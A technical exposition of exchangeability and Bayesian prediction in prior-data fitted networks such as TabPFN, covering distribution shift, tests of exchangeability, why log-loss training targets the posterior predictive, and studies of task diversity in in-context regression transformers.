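Most tables have inputs x, such as age and dose, and a label y to predict. The simplest assumption is that the pairs (x, y) are exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem then gives a random joint distribution for the pairs, which splits into a distribution of inputs, with parameter η, and a distribution of the label given the input, with parameter θ. If η and θ are independent under the prior, the inputs alone are no evidence about θ, and the posterior is

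$$\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n+1},y_{1:n})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Aswadi and colleagues use this kind of design for linear regression. Each task is a vector of coefficients, the inputs come from a fixed normal distribution, and the label is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

If η and θ are dependent, the pairs are still exchangeable, but this formula leaves out evidence. For example, if inputs fall into two clumps and the boundary between two classes usually lies in the gap, even unlabelled inputs help to locate the boundary. TabPFN's training prior has this kind of dependence. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simulator draws a random causal model and takes both the inputs and the label from it, so the inputs can carry information about how the label depends on them.

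The formula above gives the correct posterior even when the pairs are not exchangeable, provided that the labels are independent given the inputs and θ, and the inputs carry no information about θ. This covers an experiment whose designer fixed the doses in advance. It also covers *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a model learns from young patients and then predicts for old ones. Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes and the formula fails.

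A trained network may do worse than the formula. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that PFN training usually draws the labelled rows and the rows to predict from the same process. The network is therefore rarely trained on tasks such as predicting for old patients from data on young ones, and it can fail without warning. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees, on nine data sets with shifts. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift, as one would expect. Nine data sets is a small sample, however.

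### Four common failures

**Drift.** Suppose a coin has bias 0.3 for 50 flips and 0.7 from then on. After 100 flips we expect about 50 heads, so the uniform-prior rule predicts heads with probability 0.50, but the true probability is 0.70. When data drift, a model usually does worse on the latest rows than on rows held out at random. On ten real data sets with drift, Helli and colleagues found that the best accuracy of any method was 0.822 on held-out rows from the training period and 0.736 on later rows.

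**Inputs chosen in response to earlier labels.** Suppose someone has two coins, A and B, with separate uniform priors. They flip A first, repeat a coin after heads and switch after tails. Heads then tails on A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but tails then heads on A has probability zero, because tails triggers a switch. The pairs of coin and result are not exchangeable. Surprisingly, the posterior is unharmed. The joint probability of the data and θ is

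$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},y_{1:i-1})\,p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta),$$

and the rule for choosing inputs does not involve θ, so it cancels when we rescale. After one head and one tail, the posterior for coin A is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 2, as it would be if the flips had followed a fixed plan.

Each input must carry no information about θ beyond what the recorded history contains. This holds if a doctor adjusts doses using only the recorded outcomes, but not if the doctor also has private knowledge of the drug's strength, because the doses themselves are then evidence about θ. Checking whether earlier labels predict later inputs can reveal feedback, but it doesn't detect private knowledge.

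**Clusters.** Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, 100 visits from each of 10 patients, and records a fixed trait that seven of the patients have. If we treat rows as the unit, we count 700 successes in 1,000, and the posterior for the trait's frequency has a standard deviation of 0.014. If we treat patients as the unit, we count 7 in 10, and the standard deviation is 0.13, about nine times larger. Only the second posterior is right for predicting whether a new patient has the trait. A typical sign of clusters is that a model scores well on a random split, which puts visits by the same patient on both sides, and much worse on a split that keeps each patient's visits together.

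**Duplicates.** Copying every row once turns 7 heads in 10 flips into 14 in 20. The posterior standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.10, although the copies add no information. Independent draws from a distribution over a few values often repeat, so repeated values are not necessarily a fault. Repetition is a warning sign when the subject matter cannot explain it, such as when two patients' blood tests agree to the last decimal place.

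### Parallel groups

Clustered data often have a weaker symmetry, which de Finetti called *partial exchangeability*. Reordering the observations within each group leaves the joint probability unchanged, but swapping observations between groups may change it. De Finetti gave the example of two coins, which Fortini and Petrone retell. If the coins look exactly alike, all the flips form one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, the flips form two unrelated sequences. If they look almost alike, flips of one coin are still evidence about the other, but weaker evidence.

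The corresponding theorem gives each group its own hidden distribution and puts one joint prior on all of them. Given these distributions, all the observations are independent. The joint prior determines how much one group's data affect predictions for another. In the example of the drawer of coins with biases 3/4 and 1/4, if a second coin has probability 0.9 of being the same kind as the first, one head from the first coin raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.625 for that coin and from 0.5 to 0.60 for the second. If the two coins were chosen independently, the second coin's probability would stay at 0.5.

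The groups might be hospitals running the same trial. If nothing distinguishes the hospitals in advance, an analyst can treat their success rates as exchangeable too, which gives the hierarchical models common in medical statistics. If each hospital uses a different dose, the prior should instead make success rates similar at similar doses. With only one patient per dose, this becomes ordinary regression with fixed inputs.

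### Sequences with memory

When the order of observations matters, the probability may still depend on only a few features of the sequence. A sequence is *Markov exchangeable* if any two paths have the same probability whenever they start in the same state and contain the same number of transitions of each kind. Consider these binary paths:

| Path | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→1 | 1→0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
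| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three have two ones and three zeros, so exchangeability would make them equally probable. Markov exchangeability requires this only of the first two.

The difference appears when we apply the uniform-prior coin formula separately to what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. If the sequence has visited the current state m times before and moved to state y on t of those visits, the probability of moving to y now is (1 + t)/(2 + m). Starting from 0, the first path has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/36. The second has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is also 1/36. The third has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/9, because each alternation makes the same move more likely on the next visit to that state.

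Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980 that a Markov exchangeable sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if it is *recurrent*, meaning that it returns to its starting state infinitely often with probability one. In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the past only through the current state. The hidden parameter is now a table of transition probabilities, each equal to the long-run proportion of visits to one state that are followed by a given next state.

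Recurrence cannot be dropped. A process that always produces 0, 0, 0 and then 1 forever is Markov exchangeable, because no other path has the same start and transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains produces it. Because the process always stays at 0 after its first 0, the chains in the mixture would have to stay at 0 with probability 1, so they would never reach 1.

The two weaker symmetries are closely related. Suppose we list the symbols that follow a 0 in a binary sequence in one row and those that follow a 1 in another. Fortini and Petrone report that a sequence is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains exactly when these rows are partially exchangeable, so a binary chain amounts to two coins, with the last symbol determining which is flipped next. A chain with longer memory needs one coin for each recent history that affects the next symbol. Text needs a still richer structure,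 such as the hidden Markov models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

### PFNs for time-ordered data

A PFN's simulator supplies the hidden parameter, so handling ordered data requires no further theorem. The hard parts are simulating realistic histories and giving the network access to their order.

One solution is to make time an input. TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of TabPFN, turns each time step into a table row with a running index and calendar features, as *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) describes. The rows can then be shuffled without losing their order in time. But this treats the labels as independent given the inputs and the parameter, which is wrong if this week's sales depend directly on last week's.

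Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026) show in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* that, without calendar features, TabPFN-TS forecasts roughly the average of the past. With them, it can still miss a build-up of demand before a promotion or a sudden recent rise. They trained their own model, ApolloPFN, on simulated time series and gave it the position of each observation. Its error on a set of retail sales series was 5.7% lower on average. But on electricity prices, TabPFN-TS had the lower error in seven of ten comparisons, perhaps because those prices closely follow the time of day and the calendar.

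For drifting tables, Helli and colleagues changed the training prior so that some links in each simulated causal model shift over time, and gave the network a time index. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On later rows of their real data sets, this error was 0.106 for ordinary TabPFN without time information, 0.083 with time as an extra column, and 0.062 for the network trained on drifting simulations. Adding the column to ordinary TabPFN therefore reduced the error but left most of it.

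The new prior helps only with shifts that resemble those it simulates. Nguyen and colleagues tried the same network on 14 data sets with various shifts. Every shift that had harmed ordinary TabPFN remained harmful, and results on three image collections became measurably worse. The shift in one of these, PACS, is between visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, and not a gradual change over time. TabPFN-3 has a broader prior, which includes simulated causal models that evolve in time steps and tasks whose test rows are distributed differently from the training rows. On four large regression data sets split into past and future, it beat decision-tree methods tuned for eight hours. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the broader prior, because the models differ in other ways too.

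### Testing data for exchangeability

A *permutation test* compares the observed order with other possible orders. Under exchangeability, every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Suppose ten results are five zeros followed by five ones. This sequence has two runs, or stretches of the same value. Only two of the 252 possible arrangements have so few, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. For longer sequences, a computer can sample random orders instead of listing them all. The test detects only departures from exchangeability that affect the chosen statistic, here the number of runs. In its basic form, it also needs a sample size fixed in advance.

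Sequential tests can check exchangeability after every observation. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews tests based on *conformal p-values*. Each new observation receives a score for how unusual it is among those so far, and its p-value reflects the rank of that score, with ties broken at random. For exchangeable data these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a result that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Vovk. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against uniformity at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 if the data are exchangeable. When the data drift so that new observations keep looking unusual, low p-values become more frequent, and a gambler who bets on them makes money. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses this capital to decide when a prediction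 model needs retraining.

The gambler has to bet on p-values because betting on the flips themselves cannot work. Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by a after heads and by b after tails. It must offer no expected gain for a coin of any bias p, so pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1 for every p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 and then p = 0 shows that neither a nor b can exceed 1, and the capital can never grow. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove this in general and offer a different way out:

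$$R_t=\frac{\text{average probability of the data over all Markov chains}}{\max_p\;p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}},$$

where n₁ and n₀ count the ones and zeros in the first t flips, and the average uses a fixed set of weights. The denominator is at least as large as the probability under the true bias, so whatever that bias is, R never exceeds the capital of some gambler betting at fair odds. The 1/20 guarantee therefore still holds. On the strictly alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., R passes 20 at the tenth flip.

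Such a test can reject exchangeability but never establish it. On the equally regular sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., R shrinks towards zero, because each value follows a 0 about as often as it follows a 1. Ramdas and colleagues can detect this pattern by including chains with longer memory, but no test detects every departure from exchangeability. For example, if the first flip uses a different coin from the rest, the sequence is not exchangeable, and no amount of later data will reliably reveal this.

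A single sequence also cannot show whether the flips came from one fixed coin or from a coin drawn at random, since both produce a sequence with one long-run frequency. Testing a prior therefore requires many tasks. Tests of exchangeability need the data in the order they were collected. Shuffling a data set makes it exchangeable, as *Retrain or not retrain* notes, so it will then pass any such test, apart from false alarms. The shuffled table of 1,000 visits would pass too, even though a visit by an eleventh patient is not exchangeable with the visits in the table.

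## Training: why minimising log loss targets the posterior predictive distribution

A short calculation about log loss explains why a network trained on exchangeable data should come to predict as a Bayesian would. Exchangeability doesn't explain this, since it is a property of the data. The calculation applies to any model that assigns probabilities to sequences.

### The derivation

Let p be the true joint distribution of the training sequences, and let q be the distribution that the model defines through its one-step predictions. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the model's expected log loss into two parts:

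$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(x_{1:n})]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[-\log p(x_{1:n})]}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x_{1:n})}{q(x_{1:n})}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy is the loss of a forecaster who knows p. It depends only on the data, so training cannot reduce it. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from p to q, which is another name for relative entropy. It is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1,

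$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\,\log\frac{q}{p}\;\le\;\sum p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)=\sum q-1\;\le\;0,$$

where the sums run over the sequences that can occur. The divergence is zero only if q equals p on all of them.

By the chain rule, p and q are both products of one-step predictions, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t-1}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t-1})\big)\Big].$$

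Each term is the divergence between the true conditional distribution and the model's, averaged over histories drawn from the true distribution. No term can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when the model gives the true conditional probabilities after every history that can occur. If a hidden parameter generated the sequences, those conditional probabilities are the posterior predictive distribution.

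In the earlier example of three flips under a uniform prior, the entropy is 1.94, which is the loss of the rule (1 + h)/(2 + n). The loss of a model that always predicts 1/2 is 0.14 higher. Both predict 1/2 on the first flip, so the difference comes from the second flip, which adds 0.057, and the third, which adds 0.087.

Many errors are much cheaper. After 7 heads in 10 flips, suppose a model predicts heads with the raw frequency, 0.70, when the correct figure is 8/12. The average cost on the next flip is

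$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{2/3}{0.70}+\tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{0.30}\approx 0.0026$$

nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. The expected loss rises from 0.6365 to 0.6391. Only one sequence in 11 has 7 heads in its first ten flips, so this error adds just 0.00024 to the average loss on the eleventh flip. But predicting the raw frequency is disastrous after ten tails. It then gives heads a probability of zero, although heads comes up next one time in 12, and the expected loss is infinite.

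The loss includes the entropy of the data, so it does not show on its own how close a model is to its target. For simulated coins, we can calculate the entropy and subtract it from the loss, which leaves the model's divergence from the target. Nobody knows the entropy of English text or hospital records, so we cannot calculate their divergence this way.

A network can learn to average over a parameter that it never receives as input. If 1.1 million training sequences each come from a new coin whose bias is drawn from the uniform prior, about 100,000 of them will have 7 heads in the first ten flips. The biases of the coins in this group follow the posterior, a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, and about 66,700 of the sequences have heads on the eleventh flip. To minimise its loss on this group, a network has to give heads a probability of 0.667. Bayes' rule is already built into the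 sampled data, which is why Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, call such data "Bayes-filtered".

### What exchangeability adds

The derivation never assumed that the order of the observations is irrelevant. Ortega and colleagues state the result for any mixture of sequential processes. They start with a prior over sources, each of which may let the next symbol depend on the whole history. One of their examples is a die with unknown weights, whose rolls are exchangeable. Another is a random computer program that prints a sequence, which is usually far from exchangeable. In both cases, the predictions that minimise expected log loss are

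$$p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})=\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid x_{1:t-1})\,p(x_t\mid\theta,x_{1:t-1}).$$

Suppose, for example, each sequence comes from one of two equally likely sources. Both begin with a fair flip. After that, one source repeats the previous symbol with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. After 0, 0, the first source has posterior probability 3/4, so the probability of another 0 is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. Training on log loss targets this number just as it targets 8/12 for the coin. The sequence is not exchangeable, because 001 and 010 have different probabilities, 3/32 and 5/32. Fortini and colleagues note that later work confirmed the result for Markov chains and for sources that change over time.

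A real network reaches this optimum only if it can represent the optimal predictions and training finds them, two conditions that *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls realizability and convergence. Ortega and colleagues came close to meeting both in a simple case. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten coin flips, and its memory states formed a pattern much like the grid of possible head and tail counts. They warn that predictions for longer sequences depend on how the network generalises. More generally, the training loss does not constrain predictions after histories that never occur in training. If every training coin has two heads or two tails, a network with the lowest possible loss could predict anything after seeing a head and a tail.

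Researchers who simulate their data know which mixture they used, but for data collected from patients or web pages, the derivation shows only that training targets the true conditional distribution. If the data are infinitely exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that this is a posterior predictive distribution, under a model whose observations are independent given the parameter.

The symmetry also makes learning easier. Ten flips have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible counts of heads, so a network designed to ignore order, for example through its attention mask, has far fewer predictions to learn. Ye and Namkoong prove that symmetry also helps on sequences longer than those in training. Under smoothness conditions, an infinitely exchangeable model with a finite-dimensional parameter has an average loss on a sequence of length T that is within a multiple of (log T)/T of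 the lowest possible in its class of distributions.

If a coin model is exchangeable, the proportion of heads in a long continuation sampled from it is approximately a draw from its posterior for θ. The example with two sources is not exchangeable, and the proportion of zeros approaches 1/2 under both sources, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The proportion of repeats can, but one has to know to measure it.

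### Why squared error recovers only the mean

Many regression networks minimise squared error instead of log loss. If a network outputs a single number m as its prediction for Y, given data D, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2\mid D]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D]-m\big)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on m, so the best output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Training then gives no estimate of the distribution's spread or shape. If the next measurement is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the best output is 0, even though 0 never occurs.

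Two priors can give the same mean prediction but different predictive distributions, as an example from Aswadi and colleagues shows. A label is the weighted sum of two inputs plus noise, and the only observation has inputs (1, 1) and label 1. The posterior mean of each weight is 0.5 under both a normal prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each weight a substantial chance of being close to zero. Both priors therefore give a mean prediction of 0 for new inputs (1, −1). But the predictive distribution has one peak under the normal prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior, where one of the weights is probably near zero and the data don't determine which.

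Squared error is enough when the mean determines the whole predictive distribution. If labels are 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1. If the predictive distribution is normal with mean m and known variance s², log loss equals (y − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant, so the model only has to learn m. Ye and Namkoong use this simplification when they analyse a one-layer transformer.

### Training a prior-data fitted network

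Müller, Hollmann and colleagues turned the log-loss result into a practical method in 2021. Anyone who can simulate data from a prior can train a PFN by repeating these steps, without ever calculating a posterior:

1. Draw a task from the prior.
2. Draw a data set of inputs and labels from that task.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Give the network the labelled rows and the inputs of the other rows, and have it output a distribution for each hidden label.
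5. Calculate the log loss on the true hidden labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

In practice, each update uses a batch of many data sets. The derivation applies to every hidden label, so the optimal output for a row with input x, given the labelled rows D, is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\pi(d\theta\mid D).$$

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a recent group of tabular models, notes that this integral is intractable for any realistic prior. A PFN replaces it with one long training run, after which the network can predict on a new table in a single pass.

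### The simulated prior behind TabPFN

TabPFN's prior is a program that generates random data sets. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original version mixed several kinds of generator, including causal models and neural networks with random weights. More recent versions use *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise.

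According to Prior Labs, the program for TabPFN-3 first draws the size of the table, then a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Variables with no incoming arrows receive random values, and the program calculates each remaining variable as a function of its causes. It selects some variables as inputs and one as the label, then applies post-processing. A variable that influences two columns may be missing from the table, as often happens in real data. The hidden parameter θ is the entire recipe, including the graph and the functions.

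Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic data, using more than 8 trillion tokens. The simulator's contents affect what the network can do. TabPFN-2.5 struggled with rapid oscillations, for example, and Prior Labs fixed this in TabPFN-3 by improving the simulator's periodic functions. When simulated tables drift or have shifted test rows, their rows are not exchangeable, so the general result of Ortega and colleagues, rather than de Finetti's theorem, justifies training on them.

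### TabPFN-3.5

TabPFN-3.5, released in September, is the newest version as of late 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a prior close to that of TabPFN-3, but with more realistic simulations of tables that have many columns, tables whose categorical columns have many possible values, and tables whose test rows come from a group absent from the training rows. One network with 220 million parameters now handles both classification and regression. For regression, it outputs probabilities for a fixed set of bins, so training with log loss can fit the shape of the distribution as well as its mean.

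On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo rating of 1866. Elo ratings summarise how often each method beats the others. TabPFN-3 scores 1631, and a 235-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. LightGBM, a popular decision-tree method, scores 1404 even after tuning and combining several versions. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which uses extra computation for each prediction, reaches 1910. The closest rival is TabFM+, based on a model from Google, at 1823. Its margin of error overlaps with those of both TabPFN-3.5 models.

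Other developers also claim the lead. Two days after the TabPFN-3.5 report, a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026), reported an Elo of 1935 for the new model LimiX-2. Elo ratings depend on which methods are compared, so this figure may not be comparable with the others. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's new model led the single models on TabArena.

TabPFN-3.5 also ranks first on ScoringBench, which scores whole predicted distributions. This ranking is more relevant to the Bayesian argument than accuracy alone, but it does not show how closely the network matches the exact posterior predictive distribution for its prior, because nobody can calculate that distribution.

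BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes data sets split by group or by time, where exchangeability often fails. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but ordinary neural networks tuned for each data set do best on grouped, temporal and large data. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on grouped and temporal data. The temporal data sets tend to be large, so table size may partly explain why TabPFN-3.5 does worse on them. On some grouped data sets, Prior Labs also gave TabPFN the group identifier, which differs slightly from the benchmark's current procedure.

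### Training on real data sets

The alternative is to train on real data sets, which requires no simulator. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) cites TabDPT as a model trained entirely without synthetic data.

Ye and Namkoong interpret training on observed sequences as *empirical Bayes*, which means fitting the prior to data. Statisticians usually do this by choosing the prior that makes the observed data most probable after averaging over θ. The logarithm of that probability is minus the total log loss of the one-step predictions, so a sequence model trained to minimise log loss maximises the same quantity. But a transformer fits the whole predictive rule, not just a prior, so the fitted rule is not guaranteed to be exchangeable.

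Suppose someone flips each of 1,000 coins twice, and the two results match for 600 of them. Under a Beta(a, a) prior, the probability of a match is (a + 1)/(2a + 1), so the best fit is a = 2. For a new coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, this prior gives heads a probability of 9/14, or 0.64, compared with 0.67 under a uniform prior.

But pairs of flips contain information only about the mean and variance of θ. A prior that puts half its weight on a bias of about 0.28 and half on about 0.72 fits them equally well, and after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 0.71. Training a transformer on these pairs would not distinguish between the two priors, so its prediction after ten flips would depend on how it extrapolates. Longer training sequences would narrow the set of priors that fit the data.

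A simulator avoids this problem because its designer can generate as many tasks as needed, of any length. However, the simulated tables may not resemble real ones, and *Seldon TFM family* states that such a network works well only to the extent that they do. Collections of real tables are more realistic but limited in number, and a network may memorise them.

Most of the leading models rely on simulated data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic data sets, and the developers of LimiX-2 and Mitra-v2 expanded or upgraded their synthetic data. It is hard to tell how much of these models' success comes from the priors. *Shaping the Prior* points out that TabPFN v2 changed its prior and its architecture together, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the prior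 alone. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) varies the prior, model size and amount of computation more systematically, across over 6,000 training runs.

The two approaches also overlap. Prior Labs tuned the TabPFN-3.5 simulator towards kinds of data that earlier models handled poorly, which is an informal way of fitting a prior to real data.

### The training prior and the user's beliefs

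Whether the training data are simulated or real, the network's predictions reflect the training prior rather than the beliefs of the person using it. Suppose an engineer knows that a coin came from a factory whose coins are nearly fair, and represents this with a Beta(50, 50) prior. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the engineer should expect heads on the next flip with probability 57/110, or about 0.52. An ideal network trained on the uniform prior outputs about 0.67 for the same flips.

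Such a mismatch adds only a limited amount of loss if the training prior gives the true source positive probability. Suppose there are finitely or countably many possible sources, and the true one has prior probability w. The Bayesian mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the true source gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. For a source with a prior probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats. There is no such limit if the prior excludes the true source.

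The engineer can easily fix this by adding 49 imaginary heads and 49 imaginary tails to the network's input. For an exact Bayesian predictor, this turns the uniform prior into the engineer's prior. Most beliefs are harder to express as data. A doctor who is certain that a higher dose never weakens a drug's effect cannot fully convey this by adding a few imaginary patients to a table. The doctor would need a network trained on simulations that obey this rule, or a way to correct the predictions afterwards.

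## How far a trained model falls from the ideal predictor

Adding imaginary flips changes a predictor's prior in the intended way only if the predictor follows Bayes' rule exactly, but a trained network only approximates it. The size of its errors depends on how often similar data appeared in training, how long the sequence is, how many different tasks the training data contained, and whether the network can represent the right predictions.

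### Errors that a low average loss hides

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training coins are fair and the remaining one lands heads 90% of the time. A model that always predicts 1/2 has a total loss of 13.86 nats over 20 flips, which is only 0.0012 above the lowest possible average. On the rare coins, though, its average loss is 1.6 nats higher than an exact Bayesian predictor's. After 20 heads, the Bayesian predictor is 99% sure that the coin is biased and gives heads a probability of 0.90, while the model still gives 0.50. Only about one training sequence in 8,000 consists of 20 heads, so training does little to correct the error.

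The loss weights each history by its probability, so a model whose divergence from the ideal predictor on the next flip averages ε can still have a divergence as large as ε/w after a history with probability w. With an average of 0.0001 nats, the divergence after 20 heads in a row could be as large as 0.8 nats, and in this example it is 0.36 nats.

The bound is useless for inputs that almost never occur in training. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on eight linear-regression tasks and then gave it data from a new task. The posterior they recovered from its simulated continuations matched neither the exact posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for the wider distribution that the tasks came from. They could not tell whether the network or their recovery method caused the mismatch.

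### Errors that add up

An error that is harmless for the next prediction can spoil a long simulated continuation. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.52 on every flip of a fair coin. By the chain rule, the divergence is 0.0008 nats for one flip and 0.8 nats for 1,000. Someone who sees a single flip and has to guess whether it came from the model or the coin can be right at most 51% of the time. If they see the number of heads in 1,000 flips, which averages 520 for the model and 500 for the coin, they can be right about 74% of the time.

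Errors that come only from a wrong prior can shrink with more data. The rule (5 + h)/(10 + n), where h is the number of heads in n flips, is wrong for coins drawn from a uniform prior, but its predictions approach the correct ones as n grows. Its total divergence over a sequence of any length never exceeds 1.55 nats. A network's errors may not shrink this way, so good average accuracy on short sequences is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones.

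### A limited set of training tasks

Suppose a researcher draws three coin biases from a uniform prior, gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and generates each training sequence by flipping one of these coins. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss puts a prior weight of 1/3 on each of these biases and none on any other. If a new coin gives 9 heads in 10 flips, this predictor gives heads a probability of 0.58, because the closest coin it allows for has bias 0.6. A predictor with the uniform prior gives 0.83. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the first predictor *memorising* and the second *generalising*. The generalising predictor does better on average on new coins but worse on the training coins.

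Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two a transformer learns. They drew M tasks, each a vector w of eight regression coefficients, from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed throughout training. Each training sequence uses one of the tasks and has 16 input-label pairs, with label noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The network predicts each label from the earlier pairs. Training minimises squared error, so the target is the posterior predictive mean.

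Both ideal predictors have exact formulas for the estimated coefficients:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}\,w_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here $S_m$ is the sum of squared errors for task m on the pairs seen so far, so the memorising predictor averages the M stored tasks and gives more weight to those that fit these pairs better. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. It is the exact posterior mean when the prior is the full normal distribution, and its formula does not use the training tasks.

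When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, with low error on training tasks and high error on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, but much more slowly. With 32,768 training tasks, the transformer was as accurate as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

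Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences while keeping the tasks fixed. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training mostly favoured memorising. With 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. They call the point where the effect reverses the *task diversity threshold*. Lack of exposure to the tasks is unlikely to explain this, because even the standard run of 128 million sequences repeated each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

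The network also does not seem to be storing a blurred copy of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. The threshold also rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. In small networks, adding layers or width raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store more tasks.

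### Generalising first and memorising later

A network can also switch predictors during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer networks with 2.65 million weights on nearly the same problem. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. But with 16 to 128 training tasks, the networks approached ridge regression first, and their error on new tasks fell before it rose. Stopping their training early would have produced a network that generalises better but has a higher training loss.

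The change happened at far fewer tasks than in the study by Raventós and colleagues. The two studies identify the threshold differently, but the size of the gap suggests the threshold depends heavily on the network and its training, so 16,384 can't be assumed to hold for other models.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis of a network's weights, the score of a solution after n training examples is approximately

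$$n\times\text{loss}+\lambda\log n,$$

where a lower score is better and λ measures complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. The first term grows faster than the second. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore win at first and lose later. If the memorising solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example and a λ that is higher by 10, it overtakes the simple one after about 9,100 examples.

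The estimates of λ are based on how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For the networks that memorised, λ increased with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where temporary generalisation begins, as the explanation predicts. Above 32 tasks, λ unexpectedly levelled off, which may mean that those networks had only partly memorised the tasks. The analogy is also imperfect because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights.

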